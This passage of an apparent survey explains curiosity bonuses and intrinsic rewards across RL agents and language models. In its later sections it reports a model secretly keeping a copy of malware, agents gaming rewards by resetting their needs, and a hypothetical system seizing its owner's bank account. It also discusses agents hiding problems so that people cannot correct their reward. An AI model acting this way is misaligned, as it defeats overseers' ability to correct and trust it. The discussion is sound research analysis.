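### Adding the bonus after the advantage

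*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces IMAGINE, which applies random network distillation to language model answers. A small network processes each answer once, as a whole, because scoring every word separately would have favoured long answers and taken far more computing time.

IMAGINE's distinguishing step is to calculate the advantage from correctness alone and add the novelty bonus afterwards. Suppose instead that the training code added the bonus first, and that four answers out of five were right, with three of those four novel enough to earn a bonus of 0.5. The rewards would be 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.1. The fourth right answer would be below average, and the update would make it less likely only because it was less original than the other right answers.

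It also gives the bonus only to wrong answers. When all five answers to a hard question are wrong, the most unusual ones get a positive push, up to 0.5 at the start of training. The model learns to make different mistakes, in the hope that one of them leads to a correct answer. CDE and MERCI never reinforce a wrong answer this directly. The push shrinks on a schedule, and Gao and colleagues found that making it much stronger lowered accuracy.

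On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, a bonus for every answer raised accuracy from 67.1% to 69.4%, which was most of the total gain. Accuracy rose to 70.7% when only wrong answers received the bonus, and to 71.3% when the bonus was also added after the advantage was computed. Accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs, so the last increase is too small to count as established.

### How large the gains are

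| Method and model | Test | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE (surprise), Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of four maths tests | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| CDE (16 value heads), Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of four maths tests | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| MERCI, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of six maths tests | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| MERCI, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Database queries, Spider | 74.7% | 78.0% |
| IMAGINE, Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown with four numbers | 38.7% | 47.4% |
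| IMAGINE, Qwen2.5-3B | School maths, GSM8K | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| IMAGINE, DeepSeek-7B | School maths, GSM8K | 65.4% | 66.4% |

Apart from the Countdown result, these are gains of one to three points on small models. The 22% improvement that Gao and colleagues report on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, is an increase from nine to eleven problems solved out of 30. MERCI's best result on the 2025 competition is that the model solved three more of the 30 problems at least once in 256 attempts. Dai and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of CDE's gain would replicate.

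The evidence that the bonuses keep a model's answers varied is a little better. The Llama model solved 94.6% of the Spider database problems within 16 attempts before any training, but 82.9% after ordinary training, because its attempts had become so alike. Training with MERCI instead gave 85.6%, recovering only part of the loss.

CDE also gives an example of a bonus kept too long. When Dai and colleagues held the weight of the surprise bonus constant to the end, the average score was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the decay curve. They got the best result with a strong early bonus that they then switched off abruptly. The bonus for disagreement between value heads needed no schedule, since the disagreement fell by itself.

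### Whether the finished model is curious

None of the three teams tested this. They measured accuracy, and some also measured the variety of answers during training or how well the model's confidence matched its correctness, but these results can't show whether a model seeks information. Researchers have measured information seeking in language models elsewhere, but no one seems to have published a comparison of it between a model trained with one of these bonuses and the same model trained without it.

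There is some reason to expect the bonus to have little lasting effect. A model solving a maths problem without tools cannot ask anyone or look anything up, so the bonus rewards unusual sentences. Any habit it left behind would probably be one of writing, such as trying a second method before settling on an answer. In the best version of CDE, the surprise bonus also stopped well before training ended.

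The delivery experiment would be easy to adapt to language models by replacing the side rooms with documents that carry a penalty for opening. The result would matter more for models that browse the web or run code, because reaching an unusual state could mean accessing someone else's server.

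## Exploration that appears without any bonus

An agent trained without a bonus may still look for information, because information often helps it earn its task reward. Experimenters therefore need to know how much exploration to expect from such an agent.

### What one look is worth

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown button has a 0.4 probability of being one that always gives 1, and otherwise it always gives 0. If the agent has only one press, the safe button is better, because the unknown one gives 0.4 on average.

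With two presses, trying the unknown button first is better. If it pays, the agent presses it again and earns 2. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to the safe button and earns 0.5:

$$0.4 \times (1+1) + 0.6 \times (0+0.5) = 1.1$$

Pressing the safe button twice earns 1.0. The first press of the unknown button earns 0.1 less on average than the safe button would, but what the agent learns from it raises the average value of the second press from 0.5 to 0.7.

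Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for the first press of an unfamiliar button. The table shows the average total for each plan.

| Presses left | Safe button every time | Unknown button first | Unknown button first, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

With two or ten presses left, both agents try the unknown button, so an observer can't tell them apart. On the last press, the agent without a bonus chooses the safe button. The agent with a bonus still chooses the unknown one, although it can no longer use what it learns, which shows that it values information for its own sake.

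With n presses left, the agent without a bonus should try the unknown button whenever its chance of being the good one is above 1/(n + 1). This threshold is one in two with a single press left and one in eleven with ten. An agent with many presses left can therefore seem very curious while maximizing only its task reward.

The agent also has to know that the press is its last. If it thinks another press is more likely than not, trying the unknown button is better even without a bonus.

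### Learning to experiment

Training can teach a policy to explore this way without anyone calculating what information is worth. Suppose an agent practises on 100 pairs of buttons and gets two presses on each pair. Always pressing the safe button earns a total reward of 100. Trying the unknown button first, and pressing it again only if it gave a reward, earns about 110, so reinforcement learning strengthens that policy. With one press per pair, trying the unknown button would earn about 40 instead of 50, and training would discourage it.

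The policy also needs memory. If it can't remember how the first press turned out, trying the unknown button and then pressing the safe one earns about 90, which is less than never trying it.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained in this way on a much larger scale. AdA acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and receives reward only while the task's goal is met.

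Many tasks have hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The task can hide a whole rule, one of the objects in it, or the condition that triggers it. The agent has to find out by trying, and a wrong combination may destroy objects it needed.

During training, AdA had one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world reset between trials, but the agent kept its memory. An experiment that wasted the first trial, such as the first press of the unknown button, could therefore increase its reward in later ones.

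After training, AdA's parameters stayed fixed, so it could adapt only through its memory. It learned new tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. In one example, it uncovered the hidden rules in its first trials, then found a solution and gradually improved it. Memory mattered here too. A plain recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into one running summary, could not adapt in this world, while networks that could retrieve stored moments did.

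The team calls this behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration", and the improvement across trials shows that AdA used what it found out. The team did not test whether AdA would look for information it couldn't use. AdA's inputs include information about the trial and the time, so an experimenter could check whether it experiments less when it can tell that no trials remain.

Something like curiosity did enter the training through the choice of tasks. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so an automatic curriculum selected those at the edge of AdA's ability. One score the team considered for ranking tasks used AdA's prediction errors, much like a curiosity bonus, but the agent never received that score as a reward. AdA's exploration therefore suggests that a task reward can be enough to produce information-seeking, provided the designers supply tasks in which information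 helps the agent get more reward.

### Hide-and-seek

In games between agents, opponents can supply the new problems. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each step, hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so or for exploring. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

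The agents went through six stages:

1. Seekers learned to chase, and hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders began building shelters out of boxes and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it.
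6. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues then compared this with agents that had only a novelty bonus, using the distance that agents and boxes moved as a rough measure of meaningful interaction. The effect of a count-based bonus depended heavily on what it counted. When it counted only box positions, the agent moved around and pushed boxes more than with any other bonus. When it also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, or counted everything that one to three agents could observe, the agents and especially the boxes moved substantially less. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting in the hardest version.

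This is probably because the agent has to push a box to reach a new state if only the box's position counts, whereas almost any movement produces a new state if the agents' own positions and speeds count too. Somebody then has to choose which parts of the world are interesting, while opponents make shelters and ramps matter without that choice.

The evidence that the learned skills helped on other tasks is weaker. Baker and colleagues trained three groups of agents on five new tasks. One group had played hide-and-seek, another had trained on a count-based bonus, and the third started from random parameters. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, including one that required discovering the right order for locking four boxes. They did slightly worse than the count-based agents at keeping track of hidden boxes. When building a shelter around an object, they learned a little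 more slowly than the agents that started from random parameters but reached the same final score. Most tasks had only three training runs.

These results show that competition can produce complicated behaviour without a bonus, but they don't show that the agents seek information. Most of the exploring may have happened across millions of training games, as slightly different attempts succeeded or failed. A trained seeker can surf on a box without experimenting.

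The hiders' locking of ramps is closer to the drive for control. They take resources away from their opponents because it helps them stay hidden, though their reward has no term for resources. Nobody reports whether they would still lock every box in a game without seekers. If they did, that would suggest either a habit or a preference for control, and it would take further tests to tell which.

### One distant goal

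AdA and the hide-and-seek agents had rewards to learn from. More surprisingly, an agent can explore effectively before its first success, with no bonus and no easier goals to practise on.

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave each agent one observation of the state it should reach, such as a block lying in the correct bin. The agent receives no reward from its surroundings. It learns in a loop:

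1. The agent tries to reach the goal and records what happens.
2. One network turns each state and action into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns each state into a list of the same length, $\psi(s)$. The two networks train together so that the product $\phi(s,a) \cdot \psi(s_f)$ is high when the state $s_f$ really did follow the action and low for states taken from elsewhere in the record.
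3. The policy learns to choose actions for which $\phi(s,a) \cdot \psi(g)$ is high, where $g$ is the goal.

The method, called contrastive reinforcement learning, already existed. Earlier users had the agent practise on goals of varying difficulty, whereas Liu and colleagues had it attempt only the hardest one. In step 3 the policy also learns from other states in its record by treating them as goals, but the agent never sets out to reach them.

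Liu and colleagues expected this way of exploring to work poorly. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it has no example of an action that led there, so its estimates for the goal should be meaningless.

They tested it with a simulated robot arm that had to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole, and with a point that had to travel through a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The agent's first successes came much sooner, averaged over five runs:

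| Task | Trials before the first success |
|---|---|
| Lid on box | 3,197 |
| Block in bin | 9,329 |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Peg in hole | 15,895 |

The robot learned to move its hand, then nudge the object, then pick it up. It also did things that did not help with the goal, such as punching the lid until it flipped over and knocking the peg against the box. The team measured exploration by counting the different positions the object had been in. The count rose quickly at first and levelled off as the success rate climbed.

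An agent that practised on easy and hard goals chosen by people did considerably worse. Other learning algorithms almost never succeeded with a single goal, including one that received a detailed reward for getting closer. When Liu and colleagues replaced the product of two lists with one network that took the state, action and goal together, the agent explored much less effectively.

They also gave an agent in a maze a goal it could not reach. The agent seemed to head for the goal, got stuck, and left a fair number of places unvisited. They could not explain why any of this exploration happened.

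### A hidden reward for looking like the goal

A follow-up from largely the same group found a reward hidden in the method. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, assume that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average of $\psi$ over the states that follow the action, with sooner states counting for more. The quantity that the policy maximises then becomes

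$$\phi(s,a) \cdot \psi(g) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_t) \cdot \psi(g)\big]$$

Apart from the constant in front, the right-hand side is an ordinary discounted return. The reward at each step is $\psi(s_t) \cdot \psi(g)$, which measures the similarity between the network's representations of the current state and the goal.

This reward changes as the agent learns. At first the networks represent all states in nearly the same way, so every state resembles the goal. The networks then learn to tell the visited states apart. Features that those states share don't help with this, so training removes them, including the states' resemblance to the goal.

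Suppose each description is a pair of numbers whose squares add up to 1, and the goal's description is (1, 0). Two visited states start with the descriptions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their dot product is 0.28, and each earns a reward of 0.8 for resembling the goal. If training changes them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), their dot product falls to −1, so the network can easily tell them apart, and their resemblance to the goal drops to 0.

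Bastankhah and colleagues prove a version of this for many states, assuming that the goal's description stays fixed and that the visited region does not contain the goal. The agent therefore becomes less likely to return to places it has visited without success and heads for places it hasn't visited. Once it reaches the goal, the states on the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent keeps to that path.

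To check that this did not depend on large neural networks, the team used a table with a short list of numbers for each state and had the agent solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three positions. Before the first successes, the states the agent visited most often became the least similar to the goal. Afterwards the relationship reversed. A version that stored a separate number for every pair of states needed about 100 times as much experience, so compressing the states into short lists seems to account for much of the exploration.

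They also changed the descriptions directly, in a maze of four rooms:

- They gave a patch of one room the same description as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and often made a detour into the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal.
- They gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's description. The agent avoided the room during training and afterwards, and found other routes.

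The detours are the best evidence of what this agent pursues. A novelty bonus for the patch would have faded with repeated visits, but the patch kept attracting the agent because the researchers had held the patch's description fixed. The agent went to places that its networks represented as similar to the goal, and before it succeeded, these were usually places it had not explored.

This complicates the test with the two buttons. An agent that starts out treating everything unfamiliar as though it were the goal would choose the unknown button even on its last press. It would look curious, but it would only be overestimating the button's chance of giving a reward. Bastankhah and colleagues compare their agent to R-MAX, an older algorithm that assumes every unvisited state gives the maximum reward until the agent learns otherwise. Before concluding that an agent values information for its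 own sake, researchers have to check how much reward it expects from the unknown option.

The account covers only agents that try to reach a goal, and the team has no guarantee of how quickly such an agent explores. It also doesn't easily explain why, in the follow-up, an agent with an imaginary goal (a random list of numbers that matched no state) visited all four rooms, whereas the earlier agent with an impossible goal got stuck. The two experiments used different mazes and different versions of the method.

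The avoided room suggests that designers could keep an agent out of a dangerous area by editing how the agent describes that area. As with a penalty, they would have to know beforehand which states are dangerous.

### Measuring curiosity in language models

Researchers cannot usually look up a reward hidden in a large language model, so they judge its curiosity by its behaviour. Early tests measured whether a model could find information when a task required it. In *MISR*, Fronsdal and Lindner (2024) gave language-model agents access to a Linux computer and asked questions about its contents. In one version the agent had the questions from the start, and in the other it explored first, knowing that questions would follow. Carefully written instructions raised scores on the whole set of tests by 5% to 20%, but no model passed the hardest versions. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

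Even in the second version, exploration is useful as a means to an end. Like an agent with another press to come, the agent knows it will need something later, though it does not know what. If the instructions said that no questions would follow, any exploration would be harder to explain as a means to an end.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats curiosity as a possible motive for harm. It estimates how close a model is to conditions under which people could lose control of it. The model is scored from 0 to 1 on misaligned motives, dangerous capabilities and evading monitoring, and the three scores are multiplied. The combined scores of the 13 models tested ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

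Curiosity is one of five motives, along with self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety. Huang and colleagues define it as exploring or seeking information beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, and measure it with two tasks:

- In the first, the model receives 200 ambiguous requests. Its score is the share to which it responds with a clarifying question.
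- In the second, the model answers 150 multiple-choice questions in which it can explore unknown content at some cost to safety. Its score is the share in which it chooses to explore.

Curiosity scores were generally lower than those for the other motives. Many models scored around 0.5 or more on sycophancy and bias in favour of AI. When the team retrained Qwen3.5-27B to correct the motives on which it scored above 0.3, curiosity was not among them.

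The first task is a poor measure of the motive that Huang and colleagues define. Suppose a user asks when "the museum" opens, and the town has two museums. If the right answer is worth 1 and the annoyance of being asked a question subtracts 0.1, guessing is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9. A model that has no goal beyond the user's request should therefore ask, and asking is well within its task.

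The scoring still counts the clarifying question as a sign of risk. If a model asked for clarification on 90% of these requests instead of 40%, its curiosity score would rise by 0.25 and its overall motive score by 0.05. A more revealing test would include clear requests, where a question could not improve the answer.

The second task comes closer to isolating curiosity, because the model has to give something up. But the model may choose to open a file because it expects the contents to be useful. Isolating curiosity would take questions about useless content, like the useless rooms in the delivery experiment. The model also only states its choices, and a model with tools might behave differently.

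Averaging the two tasks hides the distinction further. A model that asks for clarification on 60% of ambiguous requests and never takes the risky option scores 0.3, the same as a clearly more worrying model that never asks and takes the risky option 60% of the time.

Huang and colleagues test power-seeking more carefully than curiosity. In one test, they ask the model what it would do with opportunities for power when it has no obvious task to complete. In another, they check whether it accumulates resources while planning a task under growing pressure. Together, the tests separate power as an end from power as a means, at least in what the model writes. The study has no equivalent pair for curiosity.

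To test whether the overall score predicts behaviour, they ran the models through 20 simulated scenarios, each with 20 variations, and counted how often a model did something dangerous without a monitoring model noticing. Across the 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with this failure rate. This supports the framework as a whole but does not show that curiosity contributed.

Curiosity is the listed motive in five of the scenarios, but one published example shows how loosely that label can be applied. A model had to analyse a piece of malicious software and then delete it, but secretly kept a copy, which Huang and colleagues attribute to curiosity. However, its instructions described archiving the dangerous code in a hidden folder before the deletion, and the model listed this among the things it needed to do, so obedience explains the behaviour at least as well.

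## Is reward enough, or are built-in drives needed?

AdA learned to experiment and the hide-and-seek agents learned to lock up ramps, although nobody rewarded them for either. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton make a much broader claim, hypothesising that every ability we associate with intelligence serves the maximisation of reward. If they are right, designers may not need curiosity bonuses or empowerment rewards, because a simple reward in a rich enough world would produce the useful drives by itself.

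### The argument

Their main example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To get enough nuts, it has to recognise good ones, remember where it hid them, and bluff about the hiding places so that other squirrels don't steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception, memory and language, and some way to encourage young children to make less mess. The general argument has three steps:

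1. The natural world is so complicated that success at almost any goal takes many abilities.
2. An agent that succeeds there must have those abilities, whatever its reward.
3. Agents can learn to succeed by trial and error, so a powerful reinforcement learner in a rich world would acquire the abilities too.

The reward can therefore be trivial. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new technology or build a corporation. Omohundro reasoned the same way about a chess robot, and the list overlaps with Bostrom's instrumental goals of knowledge, technology and resources. Omohundro meant this reasoning as a warning, but Silver and colleagues use it as a reason to expect intelligence to emerge easily.

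### What "enough" means

As a claim about what is possible in principle, the hypothesis is hard to dispute but does not say much. If earning the most reward in an environment requires an ability, the agent that earns the most has that ability by definition. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless. Silver and colleagues try to give it more content. They accept that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, but claim that the same abilities will also arise from rewards chosen for something else. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost at Go, and which discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. They acknowledge that Go is simple compared with the natural world.

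The hypothesis is more informative about learners with limited abilities, which are the kind Silver and colleagues mean. Their agent has limited memory, and a lion keeps attacking while the agent decides whether to run. They concede that a newborn gazelle may have to flee before it has had time to learn, so evolution must have supplied the knowledge. In a footnote, they add that an agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal, as long as it serves that goal. They even suggest that evolution shaped the baby's brain and that an intrinsic reward then guides its learning.

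So the paper leaves room for built-in drives, but it rejects the idea that one such drive could replace a goal. An agent that minimises surprise, for example, might develop several abilities, but nobody could direct it towards a wide range of goals.

The hypothesis is unproven as a practical plan. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and agree that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) treats natural evolution as proof that the idea is scientifically valid, but describes the requirements for repeating evolution as hefty.

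### When the best reward is not the goal

Before *Reward is enough*, Singh had helped to develop a theory of why an agent might need a different reward from the one its designer cares about. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated it first, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) developed it in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*. They treat the reward function as something to search for:

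$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $A(r)$ is an agent that learns from reward $r$, $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, and $h$ is the agent's whole life in that environment. $F$ is fitness, which is what the designer wants or what evolution selects for. The search gives the agent each candidate reward in turn, runs it for a lifetime in many environments, and keeps the reward that led to the highest average fitness. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the selected reward does at least as well as rewarding fitness directly, and may do much better.

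*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives an example in which a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan far ahead, but it sees a worm only when standing on it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

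The candidate rewards had two parts, one for eating and one for neglected actions:

$$r = \beta_E \cdot [\text{just ate}] + \beta_c\,\Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. An action that it took two steps ago earns half of $\beta_c$, and one it took twenty steps ago earns 95%.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
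|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 14,900 |
| Comparison: a planner that remembers where it has looked | – | – | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model of the world predicts food wherever it has found food before, so it gets stuck. The best reward gives neglected actions nearly seven times the weight of eating, which makes the bird search the corridors systematically. A designer who cares only about how many worms the bird eats should therefore reward it mostly for trying neglected actions.

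This bonus must also never fade, because the worms never stop moving. Singh and colleagues point out that the shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell would not solve the problem either. Those rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and under the bird's faulty model, the best policy is the one that gets it stuck.

### How the need depends on the agent's limits

Sorg and colleagues then let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. A bird that planned eight steps ahead could always reach the worm, and no other reward worked better than rewarding it for eating. At depths in between, the bonus helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a separate reward. That suggests built-in drives matter less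 as agents improve, though every agent has limits in a world as rich as the one Silver and colleagues describe.

Curiosity isn't always the most useful drive. In another grid, the bird could not tell apart two squares inside a dark room. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward put a weight of 0.267 on eating, 0.047 on novelty and −0.963 on places where the bird's model kept making mistakes. With this reward, the bird walked around the room and ate more than six times as many worms. A prediction-error bonus would have put a positive weight on those places.

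Drives can also be too strong. Singh and colleagues tested an agent that had to open boxes to get food, and in one version there was no food for the first half of its life. The best reward function included a small reward for opening boxes, so the agent had already practised when food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

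Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Food and sex are steps towards reproductive success, and play is a more distant step. This blurs the idea of a built-in drive, since hunger also counts as one by this standard.

They also review evidence that animals explore for the sake of exploring. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore new spaces instead of eating, and they will cross electrified grids to explore. The appeal of exploring does not fade without food, as it would if animals had only learned to associate exploring with food. In animals, at least, a drive that evolved because it was useful seems to persist when it brings no benefit.

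### Learning the reward itself

The box experiment compared 54,000 reward functions by trying each one, which would be hopeless for anything complicated. Barto's group (2010) started from a random reward function instead and improved it by gradient ascent on the agent's fitness. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues, including Singh and Silver, did this with neural networks in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Their method has two nested loops:

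$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{int}}(\theta;\eta) \qquad\qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha'\,\nabla_\eta J_{\text{life}}(\theta)$$

The inner loop updates the policy's parameters θ to increase the intrinsic reward, which a second network with parameters η produces. The outer loop updates η to increase the task reward the policy collects over its lifetime. The policy never trains on the task reward directly.

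In one test, an agent had many episodes to find and return to an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back. In another, the values of objects changed from one lifetime to the next, and the learned reward led the agent to try the promising ones before settling on the best. The search produced a reward that worked like a curiosity bonus, although nobody had written one, and it stopped rewarding exploration once exploration was no longer useful.

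The learned reward also worked for new agents whose actions had different effects, where a policy copied from an old agent would fail. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward capturing what to do, whereas a policy captures how to do it. They used small grid worlds, so the results show that the method can work, but not that it would find good drives for a capable agent.

### Is a single number too poor?

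Several critics object that Silver and colleagues' reward is a scalar, a single number at each step. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against their preference for scalar reward over methods that keep several objectives separate. Suppose a factory can have 10 units of output and no safety, 10 units of safety and no output, or 4 of each. If the designer's weights for the two objectives sum to 1, the balanced option scores 4 and one of the extremes scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced option. Rewarding the smaller of the two amounts would select it, and that reward is still a single number, but the designer has to choose the right way to combine the objectives before training. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, raise the objection again for AI systems that people want to act on human values.

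*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed with Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. For example, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and the designer wants it to press the same colour in both. The rewards for the two matching policies, red–red and blue–blue, add up to the sum of all four button rewards. The rewards for the two mismatched policies add up to the same sum, so no Markov reward can make both matching policies better than both mismatched ones. A reward that also depends on the previous button can. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a Markov reward can express a task and, if so, construct one.

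*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a scalar reward can represent only goals whose values can all be compared and traded against one another. Such a reward therefore can't represent the preferences of someone who refuses to rank friendship against money.

Silver and colleagues can accept most of this. In another footnote, they separate the older reward hypothesis, that rewards can express every goal, from their own, that pursuing any one goal in a rich world produces intelligence. By their hypothesis, the pebble collector would become intelligent even if no reward could express what its designer wanted. This defends their theory of intelligence, but the designer would still have an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

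They respond similarly to worries about how much experience learning takes, saying that an agent can learn from much more than its reward, for instance by predicting its observations or watching others. This is reasonable, but designers often supply these additional signals.

### Byrnes and Cannell on innate drives

*What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) looks to animal learning for clues about what the reward function should contain. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has done this in the most detail. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a large part, including the cortex, that learns nearly everything from scratch, and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate drives and trains the large part. A general intelligence built this way would probably need some of those drives, such as curiosity. It could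 do without others, such as the drives behind compassion, and programmers could add drives that no animal has.

In an online exchange, Byrnes and Jacob Cannell agreed that a capable agent needs some general drive, at least early in training. Cannell argued that hunger, thirst and the like are satisfied too quickly to train a whole brain. He also claimed that rewarding an agent only for the score barely works even in Atari games. This claim is too strong, since plain ε-greedy agents did about as well as agents with bonuses in most of the Atari games that Taïga and colleagues tested.

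Byrnes and Cannell disagreed about whether a general drive is enough to interest an agent in the real world. Byrnes thinks that an agent with only curiosity might spend forever simulating Rule 110 (a simple rule for updating a row of cells that produces endlessly complicated patterns) or studying the colours of pebbles. He suggests that humans avoid this partly because an innate brainstem circuit responds to human speech. Cannell answered that babies hear so much speech that they would learn to recognise it anyway, and that empowerment would then make them want to produce it.

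Cannell believes that empowerment is immune to the Rule 110 problem because it rewards influence over the world, but that depends on what counts as the world. An agent with a computer has almost perfect control over the patterns on its screen, so the screen resembles the many-position switch that Belikov expects to trap an empowerment agent. Cannell also conceded that information gain matched human behaviour better than empowerment did in the Atari and Minecraft data he knew.

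They disagreed about the desire for status in the same way. Cannell sees status as influence over other people, so he expects an agent that models other people to want it without any special drive. Byrnes thinks the desire comes at least partly from social instincts that evolved in humans. Neither cited an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

To illustrate an invented drive, Byrnes described a developer, Alice, who rewards her system for curiosity and for increases in her bank balance. Cannell called this obviously disastrous, since a sufficiently capable system would take control of the account and no longer need Alice. Cannell thinks curiosity and empowerment are enough to make a system powerful but not to make it safe, and would use them only to get learning started. Both think designers would have to deliberately add something like human empathy, but Byrnes doubts they will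 know how.

### Silver and Sutton since 2025

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton still hold that simple goals in rich environments can produce a wide range of abilities. They argue that AI systems have learned most of what they can from human data and must now learn mainly from their own experience. They also argue that rewards should come from measurable effects in the world rather than from a person's judgement of a proposed action. For a user who wants to get fitter, an agent's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and activity.

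They also suggest that a neural network could choose and combine such signals and adjust them in response to the user's feedback. This brings their view closer to the optimal-reward work, because the system would learn the agent's reward to serve a broader goal. They think this could also help with safety, since people could correct a bad reward when they noticed a problem, for example before a paperclip-making agent had used up the Earth's resources.

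Byrnes replied in 2025 that their proposal does not solve the technical problem of alignment. Omohundro's point about goal protection also applies to correcting the reward, since the easiest way for an agent to keep its present reward may be to stop people from noticing a problem.

### What a designer can inspect

A drive that a designer writes into the reward is at least visible. Anyone can see that the worm-eating bird gets 0.989 for neglected actions, and can change that weight or delete it. The pebble collector's reward formula, by contrast, refers only to round pebbles, so someone reading it would find nothing about persuasion, technology or corporations.

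A readable formula can still produce unexpected behaviour. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests homeostatic rewards, which pay an agent for reducing a need such as hunger. The total reward is limited, as it is for the information seeker, because it equals the need at the start minus the need at the end. Some researchers have proposed limited rewards as a safer target, because an agent gains nothing from extreme actions once its needs are met. In several tasks, however, the paper's agents learned to take an action that simply reset their needs, which a limit on total reward does not prevent.

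Learned rewards fall between the two cases. Zheng and colleagues' reward is separate from the policy, so a designer can remove it or test it on chosen situations, but it is a neural network with no explicit term for exploration. Designers who use a search because it finds better rewards than they can write lose much of the advantage of writing the reward themselves.

Removing a drive may also change an agent's behavior less than expected. Byrnes suggested that an agent's curiosity reward could fade out once the agent was clever enough to seek knowledge for instrumental reasons. In the planning experiment, the bird that could see eight steps ahead behaved optimally without any bonus. A very capable agent might therefore investigate its surroundings as thoroughly as before after a designer deleted the curiosity term from its reward, and the designer would have no other curiosity term to remove.

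## Curiosity proposed as a way to make AI safe

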